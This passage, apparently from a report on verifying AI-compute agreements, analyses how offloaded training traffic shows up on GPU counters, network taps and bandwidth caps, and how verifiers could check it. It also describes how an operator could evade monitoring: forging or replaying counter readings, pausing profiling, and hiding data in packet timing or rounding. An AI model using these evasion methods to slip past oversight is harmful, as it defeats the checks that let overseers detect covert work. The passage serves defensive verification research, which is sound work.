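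In the simplest schedule, each chip finishes its backward pass, sends all its gradients at once, waits for the CPU and then receives all its new weights. The speed of these transfers depends on the link and the software. The Olmo-core developers measured 53 GB/s on a PCIe 5.0 link when the data was in pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in place so that the GPU can access it directly. At that speed, the 137 MB in the reference case takes 2.6 milliseconds each way. The link would run at full speed for about 5 milliseconds of a 4,100-millisecond step and be idle for the rest. While the gradients are crossing, the rate would be about 1,600 times the average. Whether a counter shows such a short burst depends on how often someone reads it.

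Many systems transfer data far below the link's full speed. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), a paper on running models for users, reports a sustained 15 GB/s on a link rated at 64 GB/s. The causes included copying overhead and the size of the individual transfers. Maurya and colleagues found an even larger gap for gradients, which left the GPU at an effective 2.5 GB/s on a link that could carry about 55 GB/s. The software allocated temporary CPU memory, copied the 16-bit gradients into it and then converted them to 32 bits, and the GPU waited throughout. At 2.5 GB/s, the 137 MB would take 55 milliseconds to transfer, in a burst twenty times as long and a twentieth as high.

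Better-designed systems send each layer's gradients as soon as they are ready, while the backward pass is still running. The pass accounts for about two thirds of the computation, or 2.7 seconds of the reference step, so at best the outgoing 137 MB averages 50 MB/s over that time. However, if the chips process the batch in 16 micro-batches and add up the gradients on the GPU, the totals are complete only during the last micro-batch. The same 137 MB then has to leave within about 0.17 seconds, at 0.8 GB/s, which is 16 times the rate.

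At a finer time scale, even spread-out traffic consists of short bursts. *SuperOffload* collects gradients and weights into buckets of 64 MB because NVLink-C2C reaches its full speed only with transfers of about that size. At 450 GB/s, a bucket crosses in about 0.14 milliseconds. In the reference case, with 32-bit values, each chip would send its gradients as four or five such bursts.

The returning weights are harder to spread out over time. Training software commonly scales the gradients down when their combined size exceeds a limit, and it needs all of them to measure that size. In ZeRO-Offload, the CPU therefore waits for the last gradient before it starts the update, which separates the traffic into an outgoing phase and an incoming one. *SuperOffload* starts updating as soon as gradients arrive, so updated weights can return while other gradients are still leaving. It checks the limit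 afterwards and undoes the update if necessary, which happened only 93 times between steps 1,000 and 80,000 in a test with a 175-billion-parameter model.

Starting the update early raised training speed by 45% in a test with a 5-billion-parameter model. Operators therefore have a strong commercial reason to spread out their transfers, so a smooth traffic record is not evidence that someone is trying to hide a burst.

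### Systems that stream a model through one GPU

*MegaTrain* depends on overlap even more, because its GPU holds only a layer or two of weights at a time. While the GPU computes with one layer, the next arrives in a second buffer and finished gradients leave on a separate channel. Each layer has to arrive before the GPU finishes the previous one, or the GPU has to wait. Removing the second buffer reduced training speed by 31%.

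Both *MegaTrain* and the similar *Horizon-LM* (2026) pack each layer's data into one contiguous block so that it crosses in a single large transfer. A layer of the 7-billion-parameter model has about 466 MB of weights, which would take a millisecond to cross at the rated speed of NVLink-C2C. The forward pass through that layer takes about 240 milliseconds. The link therefore carries a regular series of short pulses, one for each layer, and is almost unused between them.

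Yang and Wen timed the parts of a comparable system as it trained a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. With 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, each layer's backward pass took 340 milliseconds, the transfer of its gradients took 25, and the CPU update took 195. The GPU never had to wait because the backward pass took the longest. With 64 sequences, the backward pass took 660 milliseconds, but the transfer still took 25. Gradients therefore occupied the outgoing link 7% of the time with 32 sequences and 4% with 64. With only 16 sequences, the GPU had to wait for the CPU because the backward pass took 170 milliseconds, while the transfer and update together took 197.

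### A bottleneck that is mostly idle

*Deep Optimizer States* reports that, under DeepSpeed's ordinary offloading, the 20-billion-parameter model used less than 10% of the PCIe link's peak speed in either direction. The link was therefore far from constantly full, although engineers often describe PCIe as the bottleneck in offloading. The average-rate formula also gives a low figure. Each GPU performed about 30 trillion useful operations per second on a batch of 8,192 tokens, which comes to 2.4 GB/s, or about 2% of capacity each way. This estimate excludes the extra transfers for adding up gradients.

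Transfers delayed training because other work had to wait for them, and the CPUs were also slow. According to Maurya and colleagues, the four GPUs could update about 100 billion parameters per second. The server's CPUs updated about 8 billion per second and copied the results to the GPUs at 12 billion per second. Updating and then copying took about 0.2 seconds per billion parameters, twenty times as long as updating on the GPUs. For a 20-billion-parameter model on one server, that adds about four seconds to every training step.

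The delay would be much smaller in a large cluster, because each server updates only its own share of the parameters. If the reference cluster had 256 such servers, each would update 273 million parameters in about 57 milliseconds, or 1.4% of the 4.1-second step. Offloading the optimizer step therefore delays training least in large clusters, where it also puts the least traffic on each link.

Maurya and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the idle link. During the update phase, their system fetches part of the optimizer state to the GPU, does that part of the update there and sends the results back, while the CPU works on the rest. Each parameter updated on the GPU sends three 32-bit values, or 12 bytes, across the link in each direction, whereas only 2 bytes of new weight return for each parameter updated on the CPU. With half the updates on the GPU, the link ran at nearly 40% of its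 peak speed during the update phase, compared with 2% under ordinary offloading. Training steps were up to 2.5 times as fast.

As in the earlier comparison of L2L with ZeRO-Offload, the system with the heavier traffic did less of its optimizer work on the CPU.

### Activations and lines out of the building

When activations cross instead of gradients, a larger batch does not reduce the average rate, because the payload and the computation both grow with the number of tokens. The rate depends instead on the shape of the model. If the governed chips send the inputs of all 80 layers to other accelerators, as in the earlier example of a moved backward pass, they send 5.2 TB per step in total. If the step still took 4.1 seconds, each chip would send 1.2 GB/s, nearly 20 times the traffic of a moved optimizer step.

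Sending everything that the backward pass needs across the link can exceed its capacity. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* examines this for honest offloading to CPU memory on NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. One layer produced an estimated 3.96 GB of activations in 10.3 milliseconds, or 384 GB/s, about six times the rated speed of the PCIe link. Starting the transfers earlier would not help, since the backlog grows with every layer. The developers calculated that at most a sixth of the activations could be offloaded without causing delays and decided against the method.

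Lines out of the building have much less capacity than the combined host links. If the reference model's optimizer step ran at another site, and the chips averaged their gradients before sending them, 140 GB would have to leave every 4.1 seconds and the same amount would have to come back. That is 34 GB/s each way, the capacity of nearly three 100 Gbit/s lines. A single line would need 11 seconds to send the gradients alone, so it would limit the speed of training and be busy most of the time.

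At this boundary, the total data rate depends on the number of chips. With ten times as many chips and the same batch, the site would need about 27 such lines each way, while the average on each host link would still be 67 MB/s. If the operator also increased the batch tenfold, the site would again need three lines.

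## Counters on chips, servers and switches

The third premise is that someone can measure the traffic without being deceived by the prover. Chips, network cards and switches already have counters for the bytes they send and receive. These counters can record the traffic from an offloaded optimizer step quite accurately, but the prover usually controls the software that reads them.

### Totals and rates

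Monitoring software reports traffic either as a cumulative total or as a rate. A total includes every byte since counting began, so the difference between two readings is the exact volume transferred between them. A rate is the number of bytes transferred during a measuring window divided by the window's length, so it misses traffic outside the window. AMD's *XGMI, PCIe, and SDMA metrics sampling and monitoring* lists both for AMD GPUs, with accumulated PCIe traffic in megabytes and "instantaneous" bandwidth in megabytes per second.

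The basic interface for such readings on NVIDIA's GPUs is NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library. Its PCIe throughput function reads a byte counter over 20 milliseconds and returns the average rate, according to NVIDIA's *cuda.core.system.PciInfo*. The function does not work in virtual machines that use NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU.

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is a tool for continuously monitoring many GPUs. NVIDIA's *Profiling* explains that its PCIe and NVLink rates are averages over an interval, which is one second by default and can be as short as a tenth of a second. If 1 GB crosses a link during a one-second interval, DCGM reports 1 GB/s whether the data moved steadily or in a burst.

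NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* also lists running totals of PCIe bytes in each direction for DCGM, and NVIDIA's *Field Value Enums* lists them for NVML. DCGM has running totals for NVLink only from the fifth generation, which arrived with the Blackwell chips.

NVIDIA warns that NVML's PCIe totals can wrap, or return to zero after reaching their maximum. A 32-bit count of bytes would wrap after 4.3 GB. If the optimizer step runs on the CPUs, each chip in the reference case sends that much in about two minutes, so a verifier who checked less often could miss whole cycles. A 64-bit count would last nine years on a PCIe 5.0 link at full speed. Totals can also restart. NVIDIA's energy total, for instance, covers only the energy used since the driver last loaded. A reading lower than the previous one therefore does not prove tampering.

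### A burst of three milliseconds

In the reference case, each chip's 137 MB of gradients can cross a PCIe 5.0 link in 2.6 milliseconds, once in every 4.1-second step.

Software that reads NVML's PCIe throughput once a second observes the link for 20 milliseconds in every 1,000. Rahman and Tajdari collected NVML readings at this rate in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). The chance that a 2.6-millisecond burst at least partly overlaps the 20-millisecond window is (20 + 2.6)/1,000, or 2.3%, so the readings would miss about 98% of such bursts. For a slower transfer lasting 55 milliseconds, as under DeepSpeed, the chance of overlap rises to 7.5%.

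The table shows the readings that the outgoing gradients would produce in an hour, excluding packet headers and other traffic. An hour holds about 880 steps.

| Reading | Record after one hour | Estimated volume |
|---|---|---|
| NVML throughput, once a second | about 20 of 3,600 readings above zero, at up to 6.8 GB/s | 120 GB, typically wrong by about a quarter |
| DCGM rate, once a second | about 137 MB/s in roughly every fourth reading | 120 GB |
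| Cumulative total, at the start and end | one difference | 120 GB |

The NVML estimate assumes that the readings fall at random points in the training step. If a step lasted exactly four seconds, readings once a second would catch either every burst or none. Reading at random times avoids this problem.

The cumulative total counts all the traffic, but two readings an hour apart do not separate one step from the next, and a verifier would need to separate them to infer the model's size. DCGM's one-second readings would show the boundaries between 4.1-second steps. *DCGM Metrics*, from the documentation of Omnia, a toolkit for managing clusters, gives a default interval of 10 seconds. A 10-second average would cover two or three bursts and come out at 27 or 41 MB/s, hiding the individual steps. Reading a cumulative total several times a second would give both the volume and the pattern of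 the traffic.

### What a GPU's own counts leave out

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a GPU's outgoing PCIe count as traffic from the GPU to the host or to another device, so the count does not show which of them received the data. With GPUDirect, data bound for another server can cross the same PCIe link without entering the CPU's memory. The 137 MB could therefore be gradients going to the CPU for an update, or gradients going to other GPUs in ordinary training.

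On systems whose host link is NVLink-C2C, a PCIe count would omit the data crossing that link. DCGM has separate fields for C2C traffic with and without packet headers, and NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* lists the corresponding rates in NVML.

A verifier who compares a traffic count with a predicted payload needs to know whether the count includes packet headers. DCGM's PCIe figures include them. For DCGM's NVLink figures, NVIDIA's *Profiling* says headers are excluded, but its *Field Identifiers* says they are included. A verifier could check which is correct by sending a known amount of data across the link.

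Some processors also count PCIe traffic at the CPU's end. The Linux kernel document *NVIDIA Tegra410 SoC Uncore Performance Monitoring Unit (PMU)* describes counters for the bytes that PCIe devices read and write, with a setting to select which of the processor's PCIe ports to include. Intel offers a similar measurement for its CPUs and separates transfers that the device starts from those that the CPU starts. Comparing the GPU's count with the CPU's helps show where data went. In servers where a GPU and a network card share a PCIe switch, data can pass directly between them without reaching the CPU, so it would appear only in the GPU's count.

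### Network cards and switches

If the ungoverned processor is in another machine, the data also passes through network cards and usually through switches. InfiniBand ports keep cumulative counts of the data they send and receive, in units of four bytes. The original 32-bit counters stop at their maximum instead of wrapping around, and a 400 Gbit/s port at full speed would reach that maximum in about a third of a second. Newer 64-bit counters remove this problem.

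The Linux kernel documentation for NVIDIA's Ethernet cards lists byte and packet counters for each queue that the operating system uses to exchange data with the card. RDMA, the usual method for moving gradients between servers, bypasses those queues, so a verifier would need the totals for the physical port, which include all traffic.

NVIDIA warns that software which checks network equipment every few seconds or minutes misses problems that last only milliseconds, so its Spectrum-X equipment streams readings continuously. Infrequent checks can miss brief faults and changes in rate, but a cumulative total still includes the bytes from a short burst. NVIDIA also describes a long training job in which a network card reported many retransmitted packets, which engineers traced to errors at one switch port. Retransmissions raise the byte count without adding to the payload, so a verifier would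 have to subtract them.

A port total combines all the traffic through that port. A verifier would need flow records, which many Ethernet switches can produce, to learn which machines exchanged the data. A flow record lists the source and destination addresses, the number of bytes and packets, and the start and end times. Fast switches often estimate these figures from a sample of the packets.

Suppose a chip in the reference case sends its gradients to another machine in packets of 4,096 bytes, and the switch samples one packet in 10,000. The 137 MB sent in each step fills about 33,000 packets, so the switch samples about three of them. The relative error of a traffic estimate based on these samples is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of sampled packets, which is more than 50% for a single step. After an hour, the switch has sampled about 2,900 packets and the error is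 about 2%. Sampled flow records would therefore reveal a sustained exchange between two machines, but not how much data they exchanged in a single step.

No network counter registers an exchange between a GPU and the CPU in the same server, unless the data then leaves the server.

### Who reads the counter

DCGM needs administrator rights to read the GPU's profiling counters, and on the prover's own machines the administrator works for the prover. The administrator can also pause profiling for a whole server, which makes DCGM return blank values. NVIDIA recommends pausing it whenever engineers use its more detailed performance tools, because those tools conflict with DCGM's profiling. When software requests metrics that a GPU cannot measure at the same time, DCGM alternates between them and may return zeros if the software reads them too frequently. Honest operators will therefore also have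 gaps in their records.

False readings are a more serious problem than missing ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use. The prover could also replay real readings from an earlier, permitted job, because a reading alone doesn't show when or on which chip it was recorded.

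The value of counters as evidence depends largely on who owns the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer who hides training from the cloud provider from an operator who hides it from an outside regulator. The customer controls only their own programs, while the provider controls the operating system and can read the counters independently. Existing counters could therefore be good evidence about a provider's customers, if the verifier trusts the provider. When the prover operates the hardware, they have to assume that it cannot disable the counters, alter their values or insert false readings into the verifier's records. Their classifier's 98% accuracy in recognizing training depends on that assumption.

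They propose three protections to justify it:

- **A protected read path.** The monitoring software would read the counters through verified firmware or a secure area of the chip, so that other software could not alter the values on the way.
- **Signed telemetry.** The GPU would sign each reading with a key built into the hardware. Including a fresh random number from the verifier would prevent the prover from replaying old readings.
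- **Secure boot.** The hardware would verify the monitoring software before running it, so that the prover could not substitute a version that reports everything as permitted.

O'Gara and colleagues include two related devices among the components of hardware-enabled verification: secure meters, and monotonic counters, which can only increase.

Parts of this now exist commercially in NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. A program on each server sends DCGM readings, including PCIe and NVLink traffic, to NVIDIA's cloud. Separately, the GPU signs evidence about its firmware and configuration, and an NVIDIA service checks this evidence against expected values daily or on demand. This check is available for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper chips.

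The signatures that NVIDIA describes cover the evidence about firmware and configuration but not the traffic readings, which reach the cloud through software on the customer's server. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the service, customers choose whether to install that software, and they manage the resulting data. The system was designed to help owners look after their own GPUs, so its designers had little reason to treat the owner as an adversary. It shows that a GPU can sign statements about itself, and a signed byte count would be a natural extension, but a verifier cannot rely on one yet.

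Stronger protection would also have to withstand attacks by someone who physically holds the chip. Monfared and colleagues cite repeated successful attacks on the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors. They also note that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from the threat model for its confidential computing mode, which isolates a customer's work from the rest of the server.

### Timing tests that need no counters

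For these reasons, Monfared and colleagues look for signs of GPU use that would remain available even if neither the server nor the GPU were trustworthy. A challenger sends the GPU a calculation, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If other work occupies the GPU, the answer should arrive late. They test three kinds of calculation:

- A **hash puzzle** requires many parallel guesses and a large amount of memory. Solution times vary randomly, so the challenger needs many rounds.
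- A **matrix multiplication** uses the GPU's tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.
- A **delay function** requires a long series of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Its timing varies much less than that of the hash puzzle.

In one experiment on an NVIDIA T4, a small data center GPU, a hash puzzle ran alone and then alongside language models that were generating text. A 1.1-billion-parameter model using about 2 GB of memory delayed the puzzle's answers moderately, and a 7-billion-parameter model using about 9 GB delayed them more.

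In a fourth test, the challenger fills part of the GPU's memory with random data, which the prover cannot compress, and at unpredictable times requests a hash that depends on values scattered throughout it. If the prover has moved the data to CPU memory to make room for other work, it has to copy the data back over PCIe. Copying S bytes over a link of speed B takes about S/B, or nearly a second for 60 GB on PCIe 5.0.

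Monfared and colleagues present these measurements as indicators of use, not as proof of compliance. The tests are further limited for detecting offloading because they measure how busy a chip or its memory is, not how many bytes cross a link. A GPU training a large model is almost equally busy whether it or a CPU performs the optimizer step, because that step takes so little of the computation. The tests could expose undeclared work on a chip that should be idle, but could not show where the optimizer step took place.

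The memory test might not prevent training either. If the challenger's data took up 60 GB of an 80 GB chip, 20 GB would remain. The reference model, divided evenly over 1,024 chips, needs about 1 GB per chip for weights, gradients and optimizer state, and about 5 GB for the saved layer inputs, which would fit. To prevent training on a large cluster, the test would have to fill nearly all of the memory, which would also interfere with permitted work.

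### Encrypted links and outside measurement

O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypting the connections between AI chips. This could help a verifier determine which chips belong to a cluster, allow limits on how many can work together, and protect the model's weights from theft.

Encryption hides the content of traffic but barely changes its volume. Common methods add around 16 bytes to each packet so that the receiver can detect changes, which adds about half a megabyte to 137 MB sent in packets of 4,096 bytes. A counter would therefore give almost the same reading for encrypted gradients as for unencrypted ones. But a verifier without the key could not tell from the data itself whether it was gradients, weights or something else, and would have to rely on volume, timing and direction.

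The prover could add meaningless data to the encrypted traffic to make it resemble another activity, but this can only increase the byte count. A low total from a trustworthy counter would still show that little real data had crossed.

A verifier that measured traffic with its own device would not have to trust the prover's counters. Rahman and Tajdari took a similar approach to electricity, checking a GPU's reported power use against a smart plug at the wall socket in tests of 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The host link has no connection point as simple as a wall socket. A 16-lane PCIe link consists of 32 pairs of wires on a circuit board or in a slot. To record its signals in a laboratory, engineers insert a specialized adapter between the card and the slot, which would be hard to do for every GPU in a data center. NVLink-C2C connects chips within a single module and has no slot.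 Cables between servers are much easier to reach, and an optical tap can copy their signals without help from the prover's equipment.

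## Network taps and checking traffic against declared work

A verifier who doesn't trust the prover's counters can use network taps, which are separate devices that copy the traffic. Tapping the fibers that leave a data center is cheap and captures everything that passes through them. Tapping links inside the building is harder, and tapping those between accelerators and their host CPUs is hardly practical. Offloading to another site is therefore much easier to detect than offloading within a server. A tap can also record what the traffic contains, so the verifier can later check whether the declared work explains it.

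### Splitters, inline taps and hashing

The simplest tap is an optical splitter, which is two fibers with their glass cores fused together so that a fixed share of the light (typically 5 or 10%) crosses from one to the other. A splitter has no electronics or software and adds no delay, and both parties can inspect it with a microscope.

An optical tap that diverts 10% of the light weakens the working link's signal by about 0.5 decibels, and imperfections and joints can add another 0.3 decibels of loss. According to Cankaya, single-mode fiber, which is common on longer links, can tolerate a 5 or 10% split. Multimode fiber, which is common on short links, can tolerate only a 5% split, and only if the cable runs directly between the machines without patch panels. Even a tolerable loss would raise the failure rate in a large data center, because some links already have little signal to spare.

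An inline tap interrupts the link, reads the data and sends it on. The tap can remove messages hidden in the timing of packets or in their headers, but if it fails, so does the link. It also adds delay. This hardly matters for customers' traffic, since a language model takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, but it would slow the exchange of gradients between accelerators.

A splitter cannot divide the electrical signals in copper cables. The verifier would need either a device that decodes and regenerates the signal, adding at least 60 nanoseconds on each link, or a switch chip with a built-in monitoring output. Both options require the manufacturers' cooperation, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before production could start.

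Behind the tap, a processor reduces the traffic to cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and no one can recover the data from its hash. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes doing this with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Hashing 400 Gbit/s would take up about 13% of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. Similar equipment is already used where evidence has to stand up to legal challenge. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange, which uses 60 such devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic.

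### Cost and coverage by location

The table gives Cankaya's estimates, which cover only materials and leave out the guards and inspections needed to stop a prover from running a cable that bypasses the tap.

| Location | What a tap there records | Share of data center cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lines out of the building | all traffic with the outside world | under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | datasets read, models loaded, copies saved | 0.3–0.75% |
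| Optical links between accelerators | random samples of gradients and activations | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside racks | nothing without manufacturers' help | no estimate |
| Host links | nothing | no estimate |

For a site with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya estimates about 600 Gbit/s of customer traffic and then allows for 100 times as much. Tapping the outside lines for the larger amount would take about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers, which together cost $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a site of that size, cost about $9.3 billion.

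Traffic between accelerators is too heavy to record in full. A unit of 256 GPUs can exchange data with other units over 256 fibers, each running at 400 Gbit/s. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fiber and using an optical switch to send the light from one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a hashing processor. The prover couldn't predict which data the verifier would capture. Hashing 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price. The supply of switches could be a bigger obstacle. At one per unit, 100 million GPUs would need about 390,000 switches, while manufacturers shipped about 10,000 in 2023.

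These taps miss any traffic that stays below the level where they sit. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack exchange data over copper within the rack, so a tap between racks misses a job that fits inside one. Google's TPU chips work in pods that can contain more than 9,000 chips, and a frontier training run could fit inside one pod without crossing a tap between pods. Splitters are also difficult to fit inside the pod, because its fibers carry light in both directions at once and its optical parts already use up much of the signal.

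Host links are deeper still. Cankaya considers taps inside servers unlikely.

### Forty-nine minutes for one training step

Cankaya's estimate of customer traffic starts from a unit of 256 GPUs in 32 servers. Twenty-six of the servers generate text at about 14,800 tokens per second each, a speed the AI company DeepSeek has reported for its service. Together they produce 385,000 tokens per second. Chat services often send each token in a separate message with about 250 bytes of labels and formatting, so the unit sends out 96 MB/s.

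At that rate, the 280 GB that crosses in each step when the reference case's optimizer moves elsewhere would take about 49 minutes. The step itself lasts 4.1 seconds. But 96 MB/s is the outgoing traffic of 256 GPUs, whereas the 280 GB covers both directions and comes from 1,024 chips. A like-for-like comparison has to treat the two directions separately:

- **Outgoing.** If 1,024 GPUs were serving text, they would send about 385 MB/s. If they were sending their gradients to another site, they would send 34 GB/s, about 90 times as much.
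- **Incoming.** Customers' prompts would arrive at about 7 MB/s, because they need far less formatting. New weights would arrive at 34 GB/s, nearly 5,000 times as much.

The incoming traffic is therefore the stronger sign. Operators also bring in datasets and new models, but they don't need to receive 140 GB every four seconds.

The contrast in outgoing traffic is less certain, because 96 MB/s is a minimum that counts only text sent to customers. Cankaya found no public data on other traffic crossing the edge of an AI data center. If ordinary traffic were 100 times the estimate (the margin Cankaya used for costs), the 1,024 GPUs would normally send about 38 GB/s, slightly more than the gradients. Increasing the batch from 4 million to 40 million tokens per step would also narrow the gap, because outgoing gradients would then average 3.4 GB/s, about nine times the traffic from serving text.

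When the optimizer step moves to the host CPUs instead, none of this data has to leave the server, so even perfect taps on every network link outside the server would miss it.

### Limiting bandwidth instead of measuring it

Serving a model needs little outside traffic, so a regulator could also cap that traffic low enough to make large-scale training impractical. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and find limits on bandwidth or delay in five.

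*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works through an example in which chips sit in pods of 128, with fast links inside each pod and a cap on traffic in and out. It derives the cap from Llama 3.1 405B, which used 128 GPUs for each copy of the model during most of its training:

1. In ordinary training, with a step every 6.2 seconds, each pod's 810 GB of gradients comes to 131 GB/s each way.
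2. Serving text needs about 85 KB/s per pod, roughly 1.5 million times less.
3. Techniques for training over slow networks might reduce the training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 MB/s.
4. A cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mbit/s) would still permit serving, but even this reduced form of training would take about 100 times as long.

The slowdown is smaller for smaller models. If each pod held a copy of the 70-billion-parameter reference model, the same reduction would leave 1.4 GB to send for every 410 seconds of computing. Under the cap, sending it would take a little over three hours, so training would take about 27 times as long.

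Splitting the model's layers between pods would not get around the cap. In the reference case, every token that crosses the boundary needs about 16 KB in each direction. The cap would let through fewer than eight tokens per second, so a single training step would take six days.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured traffic between two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training language models produced an average of 2 to 3 GB/s, while answering text requests produced about 10 KB/s and generating images produced up to 700 KB/s. A limit of 1 MB/s therefore separated training from serving, even when the training software exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. The test was small and did not include reinforcement learning or methods that train only a fraction of the weights. The traffic readings also came from software on the prover's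 own machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin call trivially spoofable. A physical limit on the cable would avoid that weakness.

Setting the cap is difficult because estimates of what serving needs differ so widely.

| Source | Tokens per second per GPU | Bytes per token | Traffic per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 313 | 2.1 | 0.7 KB/s |
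| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 10,000 | 2 | 20 KB/s |
| Cankaya | 1,500 | 250 | 375 KB/s |

A cap of 125 KB/s on 128 chips allows each chip about 1 KB/s, which is enough only for the lowest estimate. Servers outside the capped pods could add the formatting, which would reduce Cankaya's figure to about 3 KB/s, and compressing the text could reduce it further. But if the cap had to rise to 20 KB/s per chip, the slowdown in the Llama example would fall from a factor of about 100 to about 5. Faster chips would restore part of the slowdown, because they also finish training steps sooner and so need to exchange gradients more often.

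*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges several other limits:

- Loading the Llama model through the capped link would take about 75 days, so operators would need occasional periods of full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours.
- Services that produce images or video might not fit under a cap set for text.
- If most of the computing in future training goes into generating text for the model to learn from, a cap would leave that part unaffected.
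- Hidden radio equipment could bypass the cable, so each pod might need a metal enclosure.
- An operator whose country left the agreement could simply replace the networking equipment.

A cap also has no effect on work that stays inside a pod. If each pod includes its host CPUs, offloading the optimizer step to them would be as fast as without the cap.

### Recording traffic and checking it later

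Caps and byte counts use only the amount of traffic. To check whether declared work explains the traffic, the verifier needs evidence of what the traffic contains, but the prover will not want to hand over customers' messages or model weights. The tap can instead send the verifier a hash of everything that passes, while the prover keeps the data. If the prover later changes the data, the hashes will no longer match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also combines network taps with rerunning some of the declared work.

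Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for the lines out of a data center, which they call a Secure Gateway Device. It sits just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic, and works as follows:

1. The prover and the verifier each supply random numbers, which the gateway combines so that neither side controls the result. It uses them to overwrite parts of packet headers that a sender could otherwise fill with hidden messages.
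2. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message either.
3. A processor hashes the contents of a fixed number of packets at a time.
4. The hashes travel to the verifier over a fiber with a splitter on it. The prover receives the same light, recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else is leaving.

In this design, the two parties only have to agree that the splitters and cabling are what they appear to be, and no processor needs the trust of both. The design exists on paper and as a slow software simulation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

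Cankaya's system overview describes the later check. The verifier picks some of the stored hashes at random. The prover loads the matching data into isolated computers inside the data center, together with a record of the job that produced it. For example, if a hash covers 150 packets and one customer's answer filled the first 120, the prover has to supply that answer and the part of the next one that filled the other 30. The computers hash the data, repeat the declared job and compare the results. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have their own set of computers, and no result leaves until all of them agree.

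The number of checks the verifier needs does not grow with the size of the data center. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover who misreports one record in a thousand.

Undeclared offloading to another site would show up much sooner. In the reference case, gradients would make up about 99% of the outgoing bytes if the only other traffic came from serving text. So almost any record the verifier picked would contain gradients, and no declared job could have produced them.

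### Whether totals are enough

Cankaya expects that totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of computing spent on training, will not be enough to catch covert development or use of AI. An agreement might, for example, list approved models or banned uses. Enforcing such rules requires evidence about individual jobs, because an approved model and a banned one can perform the same number of operations and produce the same amount of traffic.

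Traffic totals have practical advantages, though. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could install simple monitors and limits in a couple of person-weeks. The readings reveal little about the prover's business, and officials can understand them without technical training. Repeating declared work also has less support so far, appearing in only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. However, Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that traffic volumes could not show which of two models a cluster is running.

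A verifier looking for offloading could use trustworthy traffic totals to easily exclude every link that carried too little data for an uncompressed transfer of gradients and weights. It would then need the contents of the traffic only for the remaining links.

### Storage, exact repetition and secrecy

Storing customer traffic is manageable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 GPUs that sends out 200 million tokens per second, each in its own message. A year of this traffic would take up about 1,260 petabytes, and the hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. Storing only the tokens and rebuilding the formatting when needed would greatly reduce the storage required.

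If the 1,024 chips in the reference case exchanged gradients and weights with another site for a year, a complete record of this training traffic would take up about 2,150 petabytes, more than the customer traffic of that entire 100,000-GPU site. The prover could regenerate the data on request instead of storing it, but only if the new copy matched the original bit for bit.

An exact match is hard because computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software, how the work is divided and how many requests the chip handles at once. A difference in the last digit is harmless to the model but produces a completely different hash. Cankaya argues that the prover can solve this by recording those conditions, and has exactly reproduced the results of a 4-billion-parameter model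 on different hardware by imitating the original order of additions. That work involved running a model, and to repeat a training step, the record would also have to specify the order in which many chips combine their gradients.

If the check allows small differences, a prover could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. For a site with 200,000 GPUs at full output, the total would be 40 Mbit/s, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. That is too slow to offload the reference case's optimizer step without compression, because sending one set of gradients would take almost eight hours.

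Even without hidden messages, a mismatch does not prove cheating, because a hardware fault or a software bug can also cause one. Cankaya notes that treating every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but accepting every excuse would not deter cheating. The parties would have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

Hashes can also leak information if they cover too little data. A language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a standard message, the verifier could hash every possible message and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialized chip working for a month could uncover meaningful sequences of up to seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

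Companies have begun testing such systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 GPUs. Lucid Computing runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

### Where to draw the boundary

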